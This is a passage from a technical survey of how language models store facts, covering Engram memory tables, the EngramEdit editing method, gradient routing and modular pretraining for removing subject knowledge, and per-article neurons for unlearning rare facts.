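This leaves out some rescaling and a step that mixes in nearby tokens. *W*ₖ and *W*ᵥ are learned matrices, *d* is the length of the hidden state, and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The gate *α* is close to 0 when the entry doesn't fit the context. In the published examples, it opens at the ends of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "by the way".

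Older memory layers, such as product-key memory, also store many vectors, but they choose entries by comparing the hidden state with learned keys. With Engram, anyone can calculate from the text alone which rows the model will read. *NGM* (2026) also uses runs of tokens, but it builds their vectors from the model's existing token vectors without further training, so its memory holds no new facts.

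Engram is already used at scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion parameters in the model's Engram tables, which cover runs of two, three and four tokens and have about 16 million rows each. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar system from another developer.

Cheng and colleagues switched off the tables in a trained model. The model kept 29% to 44% of its performance on factual benchmarks, but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer. They conclude that the tables are the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

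As with entity cells, the tables may only identify the subject, while later layers supply the facts. Other results from Cheng and colleagues fit this reading. An ordinary model can take about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person. With Engram, the hidden states at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of a comparable model without it. A single Engram module worked best at layer 2. Engram's largest benchmark gains were in general reasoning, not factual knowledge. Switching off the tables also puts the model in a state that did not occur in training, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

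Even on their reading, the rest of the model must have learned some facts, because it kept 29% of its performance on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. So we know which rows a name uses, but not how much of the model's knowledge about the subject those rows hold.

### Editing the table entries

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to write new facts into tables of this kind. They used LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in its tables. This model has no gate and averages the table vectors with the token's ordinary starting vector before the first layer.

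EngramEdit first asks the model to write four other wordings of the prompt. Like ROME, it then searches for a vector that produces the new answer when added at the subject's last token. Finally, it divides this vector among the entries for the runs that end at that token. Entries for short or common runs change less because many other texts use them. If *A* records which wording uses which run and *B* contains the wanted changes, the changes to the entries are

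$$U = (A^TA + \Lambda)^{-1}A^TB$$

where *Λ* sets the penalty for changing each entry. The calculation covers a batch of edits at once, so that two facts that need the same entry can reach a compromise.

The table shows the results after 2,000 successive CounterFact edits. The fine-tuning method trains the subject's entries directly, while MoEEdit changes the MLP layers.

| Method | Wordings used | Edit success | Generalization | Specificity |
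|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | None | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| MoEEdit | 1 | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| MoEEdit | 5 | 80.7% | 59.8% | 66.0% |
| Fine-tuning entries | 1 | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuning entries | 5 | 99.0% | 90.7% | 85.0% |
| EngramEdit | 1 | 99.5% | 75.0% | 85.6% |
| EngramEdit | 5 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Both methods that change entries left similar subjects almost unchanged, probably because most prompts about those subjects never use the changed entries. Generalization depends heavily on the extra wordings, because a run of words can include words before the name. An edit to "of Alex" does not affect a question that contains "does Alex" unless it also changes a run that both wordings share.

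After 5,000 edits, 91% of the facts used only entries that no other edit had changed. Edit success for these facts was 99.98% and generalization was 96.7%. The other 433 facts each used at least one entry that another edit had changed, and they accounted for 48 of the 49 failures, a success rate of about 89%.

Cai and colleagues also confirmed that the new facts stayed where they had put them. They tested 5,850 prompts that produced the new answer after 2,000 edits. Switching off the changes for the fact in question, fewer than five per fact on average, made 5,228 of these prompts fail. Switching off the same number of unrelated changes made none fail. Few earlier localization experiments gave such a clear result.

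But this is where the new fact is stored, not the old one. EngramEdit leaves the original tables unchanged and keeps its changes in a separate list, with one vector for each exact run. When the researchers switched off a fact's changes, the model generally went back to preferring the old answer. That answer could come from the original entries, from later layers or from both. Edits made before the first transformer layer succeed, which is one more reason not to infer a fact's original location from a successful edit.

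Tying a fact to words also limits its use. On questions that combine two facts, edited or unedited, the edited model was right 9.5% of the time when it had to answer directly and 36.9% when it could write out its reasoning. Cai and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning puts the relevant names into the text, where they can activate the changed entries. When the model identifies a subject only internally, there is no run of tokens to look up.

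The side effects were larger on zsRE. After 2,000 edits there, the model still correctly answered about 87% of the unrelated questions it had got right before.

### Training that confines knowledge to chosen weights

*Gradient Routing* (2024) controls where a model stores the facts it learns during training. The method blocks some of the weight changes that each text would normally cause, so that texts about biology, for example, change only a reserved part of the model. Developers can later remove the biology knowledge by deleting that part.

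*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer. Texts labelled as about the unwanted subject change only the reserved weights. For some of the other texts, training switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them. The remaining texts have no label and can change any of the model's weights.

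Their first test used children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In each layer of a model with 64 million parameters, they reserved one of 32 heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. To measure how much Spanish reached the other weights, they left some Spanish text unlabelled and compared the result with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish. With 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, the model without its reserved weights was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leak of about 0.7%. Leakage fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

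The leak is so small because of an effect called absorption. Once training on the labelled texts has encoded some Spanish in the reserved weights, those weights also become active on unlabelled Spanish text. Training on that text then mostly changes the same weights, even though nothing prevents it from changing the others.

Shilov and colleagues then confined biology knowledge to reserved weights in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. After they deleted those weights, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to the level of an ordinary model. It needed 13 million tokens after RMU, a method that suppresses knowledge after training. A model trained without articles on biology and related subjects also needed 92 million, which suggests that little hidden biology remained in the other weights. Confining the knowledge reduced training efficiency by about 5%.

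Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models with up to 5 billion parameters in which virology, computer security, nuclear physics and Lisp code each had their own small MLP modules. Removing a subject's modules had about the same effect as leaving the subject out of the training data, measured by how much ordinary training it would take to reach the same loss. When only half the texts had labels, models without the relevant modules did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. Models trained on data with only the labelled texts removed did as well as an ordinary model after 85% of its training.

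Much of a model's success at predicting virology text comes from knowing the language in general, which is why even 60% seems high for removed knowledge. For the same reason, the measure is of little use for judging single facts. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to unwanted behaviour during reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards.

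### One set of neurons per article

The best evidence for single facts comes from Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan's *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026). They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons, which were always active, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article activated its own fixed, random set of 100 neurons from the pool.

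Two articles share on average only 1.25 of these neurons per layer, but each neuron is used for about 75,000 articles. An article's place is therefore a combination of neurons, none of which is used for that article alone.

The researchers didn't tell the model which facts to store in which neurons. They argue that a fact found in only one article ends up in that article's neurons because few other articles change them, while every article changes the shared ones. Once the article's own neurons supply the fact, the model no longer gets it wrong, so training doesn't add it to the shared neurons. Facts that appear in many articles build up in the shared neurons.

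To test this, the researchers replaced an article's neurons with those of the article most similar to it. The model lost most facts that appeared only in the first article but kept those that appeared in several. A model trained without the first article could also predict the single-article facts that survived, probably by inferring them from related knowledge. Two methods for removing knowledge after training damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

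This design gives rare facts a known place but does much less for common ones. Many articles mention that Paris is the capital of France, so that fact should end up in the shared neurons, where it is as hard to find as in an ordinary model. Most research on localization has used common facts like this, because small models have to know a fact before anyone can trace it.

The separation also depends on the training method. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in a controlled experiment in *Memorization Sinks* that when an ordinary model memorizes natural-sounding text, that text becomes entangled with the model's general language ability and is difficult to remove afterwards. The clean results from models with assigned neurons are therefore a poor guide to how ordinary models arrange their facts.
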